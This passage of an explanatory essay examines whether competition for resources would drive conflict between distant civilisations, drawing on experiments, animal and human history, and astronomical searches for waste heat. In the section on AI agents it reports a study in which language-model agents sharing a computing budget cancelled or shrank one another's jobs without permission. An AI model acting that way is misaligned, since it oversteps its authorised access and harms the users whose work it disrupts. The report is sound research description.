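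Players can also settle instead of fighting. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict* (2013), Kimbrough and Sheremeta let one player offer the other a payment to do so. Binding offers prevented many contests, as the theory of the bargaining range predicts. But about 30% of the players who received a binding offer rejected it, and the offers were more equal than a purely selfish player would make. Non-binding offers also reduced waste, mostly because players who went on to fight spent less on fighting, although theory predicts that such offers have no effect.

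In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, McBride and Skaperdas (2014) gave the winner of a fight an advantage in later rounds. People chose to fight rather than settle more often when the game was likely to last longer, because a victory would benefit them for more rounds. This supports the earlier point that patience can encourage war as well as cooperation.

### Producing, trading and stealing

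In a contest the prize already exists, but in a real economy people have to produce what they fight over, so effort put into fighting reduces the amount there is to win. The economist Jack Hirshleifer modelled this with two players who divide their resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, and each player's share depends on how much both put into fighting.

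Suppose two sides have 20 units each. Whatever they don't spend on fighting goes into a common pot, which they divide in proportion to their fighting effort. In equilibrium each spends 10 units on fighting and ends up with 10, although both would have had 20 if neither had fought. If fighting is more decisive, so that doubling a side's effort multiplies the ratio of its share to the other's by 16 instead of 2, each spends 16 units and ends up with only 4. *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports an experiment that tested both versions with paid participants. As predicted, people put more into fighting when it was more decisive.

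The model also implies that fighting can narrow the gap between unequal rivals. Suppose one player has 32 units and the other has 8, and they share the pot in proportion to fighting effort. The poorer player puts everything into fighting. The richer one does best by putting in about 9.9 units and producing with the rest. They end up with about 12.2 and 9.9 units, so an advantage of four to one shrinks to less than five to four. The poorer players in the experiment also tended to catch up when fighting was not very decisive. In Sandberg's space race, by contrast, the richer group can arrive first everywhere and leave the poorer one with nothing. A civilisation willing to live by raiding may therefore do well against a richer neighbour, but only if it can reach the neighbour's wealth and the neighbour can't simply destroy the raider.

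Theft can also have lasting effects on trade. Kimbrough, Smith and Wilson (2008), in *Historical Property Rights, Sociality, and the Emergence of Impersonal Exchange in Long-Distance Trade*, set up an economy with three goods and three villages. People could become richer by specialising, but they needed to trade with other villages to get one of the goods. Groups that had started without rules protecting property were later worse than groups that had started with them at developing the personal arrangements on which specialisation and long-distance trade depended.

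Rivals could therefore lose far more from theft than the stolen goods themselves. However, a civilisation that fears theft can keep its factories at home and still transmit designs, so the experiment applies better to settlements close enough to exchange goods.

### AI agents sharing a resource

Naudé expects advanced civilisations to be artificial intelligences. If so, experiments with AI agents (programs that use language models to make decisions) may be as relevant as experiments with people. Johnson (2026) tested the effect of scarcity directly in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*. Seven agents using small language models repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that had room for between one and six of them. Groups of varied agents that could learn overloaded the resource more often than the simplest group did when there was room for fewer than about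 half of the agents, but hardly overloaded it at all when there was more room.

When the resource had room for only one of the seven agents, Johnson's most sophisticated group overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds. The simplest group would do so in about 26%. But Johnson programmed each agent in the simplest group to try to use the resource with a probability equal to its capacity divided by the number of agents, here one in seven. Agents in the other groups were not told the capacity. The comparison may therefore show the value of knowing a resource's limits more than any danger of intelligence.

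Agents can also waste a resource because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two servers, a larger one that could process six jobs per round and a smaller one that could process two. In one test, nine agents learned that the larger server had started working again after a failure. In all 24 groups using the model Claude Haiku 5.5, all nine agents chose it. Three jobs in each group failed while the smaller server stood idle, although any agent that switched would certainly have succeeded. Similar reasoning helps civilisations cooperate in Oesterheld's argument, where they all need to make the same choice. Here the agents needed to make different choices, and giving each a different number was enough to spread them out better in two of the models tested.

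In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents whose users wanted different things. Between 4 and 16 agents shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In one case they wanted 288 million units and had 100 million. Agents using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result when they could exchange messages and 7% when they could not. A single agent acting for all the users achieved 64%.

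In larger groups, many agents never acted, and the groups spent much of the budget on jobs that nobody finished, so most of this waste did not look like a fight over resources. Agents using some other models cancelled or shrank one another's jobs without permission about four to seven times per session, but sessions with such interference usually had better overall results. Adding a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first improved the results at every group size, and groups of four and eight then did better than the single agent. The leader could direct every agent while the budget lasted, which would be much harder for a leader of civilisations around different stars.

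## What Earth's record shows about scarcity and conflict

In laboratory experiments, people and AI agents compete for small stakes under rules set by researchers, whereas animals, hunter-gatherers and states have risked lives competing for food, land and oil. But scarcity was not randomly assigned in these real conflicts, so it is harder to tell what caused the violence than what accompanied it.

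### Chimpanzee raids

Male chimpanzees defend a shared territory and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. The best-documented killings are by the Ngogo community in Kibale National Park, Uganda. John Mitani and colleagues reported in 2010 that its members had killed 21 neighbours between 1998 and 2008, 13 of them in an area to the north-east. In 2009 the community moved into that area, enlarging its territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

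Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, worked out what the winners gained.

| | Three years before the expansion | Three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Births | 15 | 37 |
| Chance that an infant died before age three | 41% | 8% |
| Surviving offspring of a female who lived to 50 under these conditions | 2.2 | 7.4 |

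Trees in the territory were no more likely to be in fruit after the expansion than before, so a run of good fruiting seasons does not explain the change. Wood and colleagues think the females were better fed because they had more land and less competition for food within the group. They add that the neighbours, who sometimes kill infants, may have become too weak to do so. The winners may therefore have gained safety as well as food, and one expansion by one community can't show how much each contributed.

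These chimpanzee killings fit the resource-competition model better than almost anything else in nature, but they do not show that hardship causes violence. The chimpanzees at Ngogo killed often even though their fruit supply had been growing over the long term. Food was scarce there only in the sense that more of it led to more surviving young.

The attacking chimpanzees also took very little risk. In Popular Science's *Chimpanzees’ brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom*, Mitani describes groups of 10 to 20 isolating a single neighbour and killing it, sometimes within 12 to 14 minutes. The hawk–dove game predicts restraint when both sides run the same risk of injury, but here the attackers risked far less than their victim.

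The Ngogo chimpanzee community grew from 154 members in early 2010 to about 190 in 2018, by which time it had split into a Western group of 83 and a Central group of 107. Over the next seven years, according to *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (2026), the smaller Western group attacked the Central group 24 times and killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants.

UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) links the split to social changes. Several males who may have held the community together had died a year before the two halves began to avoid each other, and the male hierarchy was changing. The community's size may have mattered too, since groups of other primates often split in ways that reduce competition for food. Decades of companionship did not protect the victims of later attacks once the groups had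 separated. Settlements founded from the same planet might also not stay friendly for long.

### Skeletons from central California

*Resource scarcity drives lethal aggression among prehistoric hunter-gatherers in central California* (Allen, Bettinger and colleagues, 2016) tested two explanations of violence in small human societies. One is that people fight when they have most to gain, in which case violence should be more common where food is scarce. The other is that leaders force them to fight, in which case violence should be more common in societies with more complex politics.

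The researchers used 3,939 skeletons from 127 sites, dating from about AD 420 to 1720. They looked for cuts and embedded arrowheads and found 303 cases, 286 of which dated from around the time of death. They then compared the share of injured skeletons in the territories of 19 language groups with plant growth there, as satellites measure it today, and with the complexity of each group's politics, as later ethnographers described it.

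Injuries were more common where the land was poorer, and plant growth alone accounted for about 30% of the variation. Political leadership alone accounted for 31%, with injuries peaking at middling levels of leadership, but this relationship was no longer statistically significant once the analysis included plant growth. Blows to the skull, which were usually not fatal, were unrelated to either plant growth or political leadership.

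This is good evidence that poor land and deadly violence went together in one region. It is weaker evidence that politics does not matter, because none of the 19 groups had anything like a state. The skeletons also can't show whether someone died attacking or defending, or whether the killer came from a neighbouring group or the victim's own.

Allen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their result. The first is that hungry people may have raided neighbours who had too little to tolerate theft. The second is that people had spread out until everyone could find about the same amount of food, so those on poor land were no hungrier than anyone else but had larger territories, vaguer borders and neighbours they hardly knew. They might then have fought over conflicting claims and misunderstandings. Widely separated civilisations could have the same problem even if all of them had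 plenty.

The Californian pattern does not hold for hunter-gatherers in general. McCool, Vernon and colleagues (2022) compared 53 populations from around the world in *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence*. Farmers were more violent where land was poor and patchy, but foragers, and people who combined foraging with small-scale farming, were more violent where it was rich and uniform. The researchers propose that farmers fight for goods they can store, while foragers fight directly for status, allies and mates, and are more able to do so when food is plentiful.

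The reversal may partly result from how violence was measured, since the figures for farmers come from injured skeletons and those for the other groups come from reports of killings. McCool and colleagues call their explanation tentative. If it is right, more resources would not always bring peace, because groups would still compete for status, and one group can rise only if another falls.

### Oil near the border

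Conflicts between states are better documented than conflicts between foragers. *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2013) covers 606 pairs of countries that shared a border or lay within 400 miles of each other by sea, from 1946 to 2008. It counts a pair as hostile in any year when one side used force against the other, for instance through an attack, a blockade or a full-scale war. The next table gives the paper's estimates with other conditions held at average levels.

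| Where the oil is | Chance of hostility in a year |
|---|---|
| Neither country has any | 3.1% |
| One country has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
| One country has oil, very far from the border | About the same as with no oil |
| Both have oil, one at the border and the other very far away | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at equal, middling distances | 4.1% |

Oil near a border is easier to seize, because an invading army meets more resistance and has longer supply lines the farther it advances. A country's total oil made little difference to the risk of conflict. Countries with oil were less likely than their neighbours to start a conflict, as one would expect if the neighbours wanted the oil.

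The pattern also holds for oil discovered after the border was set, so it isn't just a result of states drawing borders around oilfields. But the estimates come mainly from comparing a country's relations with different neighbours. When Caselli and colleagues compared each pair of countries only with itself over time, most of the effects were no longer statistically significant, because discoveries and border changes were too rare. The results suggest that a resource within easy reach makes fighting more tempting, but their theory assumes that the two sides cannot reach a deal, so the work does not explain why they failed to divide the resource.

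Fighting was usually limited, and full-scale war, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, occurred in only 0.4% of observations. The effect of distance is probably the most relevant finding for advanced civilisations. On Earth, a few hundred kilometres of hostile territory can make a valuable resource not worth attacking, and light years should offer even more protection unless attackers can live off what they find on the way.

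### Shortage or abundance?

Studies of resources and war often use "scarcity" for shortages of things like water or farmland, and "abundance" for rich deposits of things like oil or diamonds. Koubi, Spilker and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research on both in *Do natural resources matter for interstate and intrastate armed conflict?* They found rather weak support for the claim that scarcity leads to armed conflict, and some evidence that abundance does.

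This result weakens the resource-competition model less than it seems to. Even a rich oilfield is scarce, in the sense used here, if two groups together want more than it holds. The review is evidence against the idea of desperate civilisations fighting over the last remaining resources. People seem more likely to fight over a concentrated resource that the winner can hold and sell, and a star is a very concentrated source of energy.

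Resources are linked to wars within states more often than to wars between them. In 2010, resources were at issue in 80 of the world's 363 recorded political conflicts. Of those 80, 50 were within a single state, and only seven were about resources alone. *Revisiting the Resource Curse in the Age of Energy Transition* (2024) describes how mineral wealth may lead to civil war by weakening a government's administration, making control of the state more valuable, or harming the people who live near the mines.

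In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Arezki and Brueckner (2021) found that income from natural resources is associated with a higher risk of civil conflict only in countries that spend a small share of their income on the military. Perhaps strong armies deter rebels, though governments with large armies may differ in other ways. Much of the detailed evidence on resources and conflict comes from single countries, or from a few minerals in sub-Saharan Africa. To broaden this evidence, Denly, Findley and colleagues assembled local data on 197 resources in several regions for *Do Natural Resources Really Cause Civil Conflict?*

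Civil wars are a poor guide to relations between distant civilisations, because the two sides live in the same country and want to control the same government. They may be a better guide to conflict within a civilisation, where rival factions could fight over who controls its star.

### Bakeless's twenty wars

Economists still cite a much older count by Bakeless (1921). In *The Economic Causes of Modern War*, he listed 20 principal wars between 1878 and 1918 and judged that 14 were at least partly economic in origin. He then added two more, including the First World War, for a total of 16. Before reaching that total, he had already claimed that every war would prove to have an economic factor.

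Bakeless's method makes it hard to avoid finding an economic cause. Bakeless attributed colonial and imperial expansion to economic need, then traced all of the original 14 wars to such expansion. Britain invaded Afghanistan in 1878 because it feared that Russia might threaten India from there. Bakeless's answer to whether this was an economic war was "Directly, no. Indirectly, yes," because India was valuable. Someone counting wars caused by fear could include the same invasion. Bakeless found that the main causes of the Greco-Turkish War of 1897 were racial, religious and humanitarian, but pointed out that Crete was a rich island.

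The count also includes no cases of peace, which are needed to test whether economic rivalry causes war. In the same period, European powers divided most of Africa among themselves without going to war with one another over it, though they fought many wars against Africans. Britain and Russia settled their rivalry in Asia by an agreement in 1907. The figure of 14 out of 20 shows that economic interests were common among states that fought, but they may have been just as common among states that did not.

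Individual cases on the list are more informative than the total. The war of 1879–1883 between Chile and an alliance of Bolivia and Peru really was about minerals. Bolivia and Chile had never fixed their border in the Atacama Desert because they thought the land was worthless. Then people found guano and nitrates there, both good fertilisers, and in 1866 the two countries agreed to share the revenue. In 1874 Chile gave up its share in return for a promise not to raise taxes on its citizens in the area. Bolivia later taxed a Chilean nitrate company and ordered the seizure of its property. Chile landed troops and took the nitrate fields in the war that followed.

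Chile and Bolivia fought over minerals, but they had twice agreed on how to divide them, so a deal was possible. The deal failed because of a commitment problem: nothing forced Bolivia to keep its promise. Civilisations might likewise leave a region unclaimed until one of them discovered that it was valuable.

### Trade and the decline of conquest

Trade can restrain rivals by giving them more to lose from war. *Conflicts and the New Scramble for African Resources* (2024) traces this idea to Montesquieu and cites a 1980 economic model by Polachek that supports it.

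Europe before 1914 is the hardest case for this theory. Engelsberg Ideas' *Did globalisation cause the First World War?* credits economic ties with restraining war from the 1870s to the 1910s. But those ties also created weaknesses, and British planners studied how to use naval and financial power to wreck Germany's economy. In *free trade and war*, the economist Branko Milanovic summarises a stronger argument by the historian Avner Offer, who held that Britain and Germany's specialisation in manufacturing created the need for a war machine and was the root cause of the war.

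Trade can encourage war as well as peace, because it leaves each side dependent on supplies that an enemy could cut off. Both effects should be weaker in trade between stars. A civilisation that buys only scientific results and works of art can't be starved into surrender, but it also loses less if the trade stops.

Conquest has become much rarer since 1945, when the United Nations Charter banned the use of force against another state's territory. In Caselli and colleagues' data, borders changed in only 0.4% of observations. The clearest attempt to seize a whole country for its wealth was Iraq's annexation of oil-rich Kuwait in 1990, and a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out within seven months.

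The trend has partly reversed. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, then declared that four more Ukrainian regions belonged to it. The invasion shows that the ban on conquest is not self-enforcing, but it fits the resource-competition model poorly. Russia already had more land than any other country, and its leaders spoke mainly of security and a shared history with Ukraine.

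Several things may explain why conquest became rarer, including nuclear weapons, alliances, the legal ban on it and changes in what makes countries rich. An invader can seize a mine more easily than the skills of a workforce. Civilisations with self-copying machines might not need anyone else's workforce, in which case matter and energy would again be the main things worth taking.

Luck may also have played a part. If wars between great powers broke out at random, twice a century on average, there would still be about a 20% chance of going 80 years without one. The absence of such wars is encouraging, but it has been too short to establish that the risk has fallen permanently.

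### Antarctica

The closest thing on Earth to an agreement about unclaimed planets is the Antarctic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Britain and Chile overlapped. In 1952 Argentine sailors had fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land at Hope Bay.

The Antarctic Treaty left existing territorial claims unresolved, banned new ones, and provided that nothing a country did while the treaty was in force would strengthen or weaken a claim. This removed much of the reason to race for territory. The treaty also banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and let members inspect one another's stations at any time. When Argentina and Britain went to war over the Falkland Islands in 1982, they did not extend the fighting to the treaty area, and both remained members.

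No world government enforces the agreements on Antarctica, including one that has banned mining there since 1998. The ban has no end date, but from 2048 any member with voting rights can call for a review.

Antarctica's mining ban has not had a hard test, because ice and distance would make mining there very expensive. Fishing is a better test, since people already compete for Antarctic fish and krill. A separate agreement limits catches, but illegal boats took large amounts of toothfish in the 1990s, and members have since blocked one another's plans for new marine reserves. Still, when krill boats reached the overall catch limit in 2025, the fishery closed early. The rules have reduced the waste, although countries still compete.

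The Antarctic Treaty shows that rivals can restrain themselves before they know what a territory is worth, even with no authority above them. It helped that inspectors can reach an Antarctic station within days and that the treaty's members meet every year, but both conditions would be hard to reproduce between stars. Civilisations that wanted a similar treaty would have to sign it before their settlers set out, and might not discover a breach for centuries.

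### The conquest of the Americas

Stephen Hawking and many others have compared contact with a more advanced civilisation to the arrival of Europeans in the Americas. Resources were a large part of the Europeans' motive. Spanish expeditions sought gold, silver, land and forced labour, and the Crown usually took a fifth of the precious metals. Spain also wanted to spread Christianity and to stay ahead of other European powers. Its rivalry with Portugal was less violent than its conquest of the Americas. In the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, the two countries agreed, without consulting the inhabitants, on a line dividing the newly found lands between them.

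Most of the Spanish conquerors were private adventurers who came to get rich, not because Spain was short of resources. They had often borrowed money to go. Hernán Cortés sailed for Mexico in 1519 against the orders of the governor of Cuba, which supports Armstrong and Sandberg's argument that a small group can start an expansion its own society has not approved.

Local allies, civil war and disease, rather than greed, help explain how so few Spanish invaders defeated the Aztecs and Incas. Cortés started with about 500 soldiers, but tens of thousands of people from Tlaxcala and other cities joined him against the Aztecs. Francisco Pizarro reached Peru just after a civil war among the Incas. Smallpox and other diseases killed far more people than the Spanish armies did, and by many estimates the population of the Americas fell by around 90% in 150 years.

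Where these advantages were missing, the result was often different. Norse settlers reached Newfoundland about a thousand years ago but soon left, partly because of fights with the inhabitants, according to the sagas. The Mapuche of southern Chile kept their independence from Spain for more than two centuries. Europeans wanted land and wealth in all these places, so the outcomes depended largely on how strong each side was.

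Much of this would not carry over to contact between stars.

- **Disease.** Europeans and Americans belonged to one species and could catch the same infections. Microbes from another planet would probably be badly adapted to living in human bodies.
- **Local allies.** Cortés needed interpreters and knowledge of local politics. Visitors who could not understand a planet's languages would find it hard to turn its inhabitants against one another.
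- **Shipping.** Silver was valuable enough to send across an ocean in a wooden ship. Almost no material would be worth sending home across several light years.
- **Labour.** The Spanish wanted people to work in their mines and fields, which gave them a reason to keep them alive. Visitors with capable machines would have no such reason.

The last difference makes the comparison look too hopeful, because the results could be even worse where settlers wanted land and had little use for its inhabitants. Bakeless lists the taking of tribal land among the causes of the Herero uprising in German South West Africa, now Namibia. German forces killed most of the Herero between 1904 and 1908.

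The technology gap would probably differ in size too from the one between Spain and the Aztecs, which was perhaps a few thousand years in metalworking and weapons. If two civilisations arose at random times in the past billion years, the chance that they did so within 10,000 years of each other would be only about one in 50,000. Either one civilisation would be hopelessly outmatched, or both would have had time to learn nearly everything about weapons. The Spanish conquest, by a few hundred soldiers with local help, lies between these cases. Humans meeting a very old civilisation would be far weaker than the Aztecs were, and their fate would depend almost entirely on what it wanted.

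### One planet

All these cases come from one planet, and many of them are related. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* puts deaths from fighting between groups at 69 to 287 per 100,000 chimpanzees a year across nine communities, about the same as among human hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. But according to *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees*, nobody knows whether humans and chimpanzees inherited this behaviour from a common ancestor or developed it separately. There is more reason to expect it elsewhere if it evolved twice, because two species that inherited it from the same ancestor amount to one observation.

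Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and researchers have never confirmed a lethal raid by one bonobo group on another. Neighbouring groups often meet and feed together. A biologist who knew only bonobos might have very different expectations about conflict between groups.

More human cases do little to solve this problem. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 90% or 50% of technological species fight over resources. Learning that humans do raises the probability of the higher figure from 50% to 64%. Studying another 606 pairs of countries would hardly change that probability, because people in every country belong to the same species and share its appetite for status and readiness to distrust outsiders. States also copy one another's weapons, laws and ideas about what is worth fighting for.

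No animal or state has ever traded, made a threat or fought a war across interstellar distances. The nearest star beyond the Sun is more than four billion times as far from Earth as Mexico is from Spain. Rivals on Earth are much closer together, and chimpanzees can simply walk to their neighbours' territory. Yet distance still matters here. Spain struggled to control Cortés even though its ships crossed the Atlantic in a couple of months, and a few hundred kilometres seem to be enough to make an oilfield much less tempting to seize.

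## What astronomical observation can test

If two civilisations have ever met in space, telescopes could show some of the results. Astronomers should expect to see different things under different versions of the resource-competition model.

| If civilisations... | Astronomers should see... |
|---|---|
| settle whole galaxies and use most of the starlight | galaxies that are dim in visible light and bright in infrared |
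| race outwards for unclaimed territory | huge round regions of altered galaxies, unless the frontier moves almost as fast as its own light |
| burn matter to win the race | regions with less starlight than their mass would normally produce |
| hide from attackers, or save their energy for a colder universe | little or nothing |

Even a wasteful race might leave a galaxy looking fairly normal, since Hanson's 1998 model predicts vast unused resources behind the frontier.

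### The Hart–Tipler argument

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that the absence of visitors on Earth is itself evidence. He calculated the 650,000-year crossing time for the Milky Way mentioned earlier, and the galaxy is more than 10,000 times older than that. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler added self-copying probes to the argument. He reasoned that if anyone in the Milky Way had launched such probes long ago, they would be here by now. Since they are not here, he concluded that nobody had launched them and that no other technological civilisation had ever arisen in the galaxy.

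The last step assumes that at least one civilisation would have sent probes if any had existed. Kipping (2026) reviews the main replies in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*. Carl Sagan and William Newman suggested that the probes' owners might have deliberately left the Solar System alone, or that other civilisations might have built machines to hunt the probes down. But leaving us alone would require agreement across the whole galaxy, and in later simulations, hunters did not usually reduce the number of probes by much. Settlement might also leave large gaps, one of which could contain the Sun. Kipping thinks this is more plausible for living settlers, who need suitable planets, than for machines that can copy themselves almost anywhere.

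Kipping then extends the argument to the whole universe. In this model, probes spread in all directions from any galaxy where somebody launches them, and no new civilisations arise in the places they reach. If X is the expected number of launches that were early and close enough to have reached a given galaxy by now, the share of the universe that the probes have filled is

1 − e^(−X).

The next table shows how few launches would have filled half of the universe by today.

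| Speed of the probes | Earliest launch, in years after the Big Bang | Launches needed to fill half the universe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 7.3 billion | 1 per 240,000 galaxies |
| 10% of light speed | 4.5 billion | 1 per million galaxies |
| Almost light speed | 4.5 billion | 1 per billion galaxies |

X rises with the cube of the probes' speed, so probes that are ten times as fast need only a thousandth as many launches to fill the same share of the universe. X is proportional to the number of launches, so if a given number would fill half the universe, ten times as many would fill 99.9% of it. These figures are a simple baseline rather than a forecast, because Kipping assumes that probes never stop or fail.

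The Hart–Tipler argument is a problem for the resource-competition model because it shares the model's premise that some civilisations expand without limit, but its conclusion is that humanity has no neighbours to compete with.

### Waste heat from stars

The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in 1960 that the energy a civilisation uses must eventually leave as heat. A swarm of solar collectors around a star, known as a Dyson sphere, would absorb visible light and give off infrared. Dust around a star does the same, so an infrared glow is not enough to identify a Dyson sphere.

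Project Hephaistos, a search led from Uppsala University, examined about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and reported seven candidates in 2024. All were red dwarfs, which are small, cool stars, and each gave off extra infrared. A swarm capturing 7% to 17% of the star's light could explain it. In the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied these seven and three similar stars. They found ordinary red dwarfs with no sign of being young, which is often why a star is dusty, and could not account for most of the extra infrared.

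Using the James Webb Space Telescope, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) found in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper that the infrared near two of the stars came from distant galaxies almost directly behind them. The stars and galaxies appear about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) apart. The original search used infrared images from the WISE satellite, which are too blurred to separate objects that close together.

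The search team had expected few such coincidences. The chance that a suitable galaxy lay behind any one star was about 12 in a million. The team applied this figure only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at long infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But WISE may have detected some of those stars only because a galaxy lay behind them. Applying the figure to all 5 million stars gives about 60 cases, although other checks would have removed many of them.

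Background galaxies may explain most of the other candidates too. Radio observations had already found a galaxy behind a third star. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) compared the position of each remaining star with the position of its infrared source. They found strong evidence of contamination for two stars, suggestive evidence for one and marginal evidence for two more. The other four showed no obvious sign of it, but two of them were the stars that the Webb telescope later explained. Finding no sign of contamination with this test is therefore only weak evidence that the infrared comes from the star.

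New candidates keep appearing. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) describes a small star whose excess infrared light passed every check of the WISE data, although those data could not rule out a hidden object almost exactly behind it. A sharper infrared image would show whether such an object is there.

### Waste heat from galaxies

Galaxies are a better test of energy use on the largest scale, because a civilisation that had filled one could change the light of billions of stars. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) reported, as the first result from WISE, that civilisations using a whole galaxy's starlight are very rare nearby. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015) covered about 100,000 galaxies and other extended objects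 and found none that turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat.

Radio telescopes can help distinguish a civilisation's waste heat from the infrared glow of dust. In most galaxies infrared and radio emission rise together, but waste heat would add infrared without adding radio. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) applied this test to the most suspicious galaxies in the survey and concluded that galaxy-wide civilisations are very rare or do not exist. Chen and Garrett (2021), in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, applied it to 16,367 sources and were left with four unusual ones. They kept two of these as possible hosts of civilisations because astronomers knew little about them.

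Two searches from 2026 are much more sensitive. In one of them, *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) calculated the maximum waste heat each of 19,617 galaxies could be emitting by treating all its long-wavelength infrared light as possible waste heat. The typical maximum was between 1.7% and 2.9% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way.

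When a survey of N galaxies finds none of the kind it is looking for, the true share of such galaxies is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because a larger share would probably have produced at least one detection. Huang and colleagues conclude that at most 0.016% of nearby galaxies, or one in 6,200, turn more than about a fifth of their starlight into heat at around room temperature.

Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, object that this method can set an upper limit but could never detect a civilisation. It also excludes galaxies with strong infrared emission from new stars or active black holes, where a civilisation might appear. Huang and colleagues had found that including those galaxies hardly changed their overall limit.

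Curtis and colleagues modelled the stars, dust and black holes of 129 galaxies in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared. A swarm of collectors has to remove as much starlight as it adds in infrared. Dust also reddens the light of a galaxy's gas, but waste heat would not. When they added artificial waste heat to the data, they could detect it at levels as low as 4–5% of the starlight in galaxies that had stopped forming stars. They detected none in the 129 real galaxies. Because the sample is small, the overall limit is weaker, with fewer than 2.6% of galaxies containing swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight.

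These searches are strong evidence against the first row of the opening table, at least nearby. They are much weaker evidence against civilisations that use less energy. Neither search would detect a civilisation using 0.1% of the Milky Way's starlight, although it would use more than 10²⁰ times as much energy as humanity does. The typical galaxy in the larger sample is also about 270 million light years away, so astronomers see it as it was about 270 million years ago.

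Very cold waste heat would be hard to find with WISE. In 2016 the astronomer Brian Lacki looked for galaxies enclosed so completely that they glow at just above the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, and found none among about 3 million. But his search could have missed a civilisation that enclosed only dim, long-lived stars, which would be the most useful to a patient civilisation and contribute little of a galaxy's light.

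### The grabby aliens model

If some civilisations expand without limit, there must be a reason why nobody has seen them. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that such civilisations are common but far away, and that how early humanity appeared is evidence for them. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a constant speed, visibly changes the territory it takes, prevents others from arising there and never dies out on its own.

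The argument begins with the hard-steps model, which the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. A hard step is a change, perhaps the origin of life, that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If a civilisation requires n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation.

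Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. On the few planets that complete them all, each step takes T/(n + 1) on average, however difficult it is, where T is the total time the planet is habitable. The time left after the last step has the same average. Earth should be habitable for about 5.4 billion years in total and has about 1.1 billion left, which suggests four hard steps. Life began within about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12 or 13. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate and treat 3 to 12 as plausible.

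Humanity then seems to have arrived very early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times as long, and under the power law, civilisations are much more likely to appear on planets with more time. With six hard steps, humanity would be among the earliest 11% of civilisations even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years. If some planets last for over a trillion years, it would be in the earliest 1%.

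Grabby civilisations would explain why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history. If they will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that sees an empty sky has to appear before then. Hanson and colleagues treat today's date as a random draw from the dates on which grabby civilisations begin, which lets them estimate how often such civilisations arise.

Some researchers infer the speed of expansion from the absence of visible alien civilisations. If a civilisation began to spread from a billion light years away, and space itself were not expanding, the first light from its spread would take a billion years to reach us, and its frontier would arrive later.

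| Speed of the frontier | Frontier arrives after | Time in which we could see it coming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of light speed | 10 billion years | 9 billion years |
| 50% | 2 billion years | 1 billion years |
| 90% | 1.1 billion years | 0.1 billion years |

If grabby civilisations expanded slowly, most young civilisations would see the frontier of at least one, usually much larger in the sky than the full Moon. We see none, which fits badly with expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light. Hanson and colleagues conclude that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light.

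Computer simulations then give the following estimates:

- Grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume.
- Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the density of galaxies that the paper assumes, such a territory would be roughly 400 million to 2.5 billion light years across.
- Humanity's descendants could meet one in about 200 million to 2 billion years.

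The model covers expansion only until two civilisations meet. Hanson and colleagues allow that the two might then fight or keep a peaceful border. Their estimate of each civilisation's final territory assumes that both sides stop and keep what they have, so it can't be evidence that they would do so. If the model is right, civilisations are racing for territory across much of the universe, possibly without any wars.

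### Objections to the grabby model

Kipping notes that Mills and colleagues challenged the hard-steps model in 2025. They argued that complex life may have appeared on Earth once conditions such as the oxygen level allowed it, without a long wait for improbable events. If they are right, the power law would lose its main support, but humanity could still seem early if planets around small, long-lived stars are habitable.

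A deeper problem is the choice of reference class, the group that humanity is assumed to be typical of. Hanson and colleagues choose civilisations at the moment they become grabby, which humanity has not done and may never do. They reply that a person on a strange planet can learn about its gravity by judging how high they could jump, even if they never jump. This reply works only if early civilisations are as likely to become grabby as late ones, which the model assumes.

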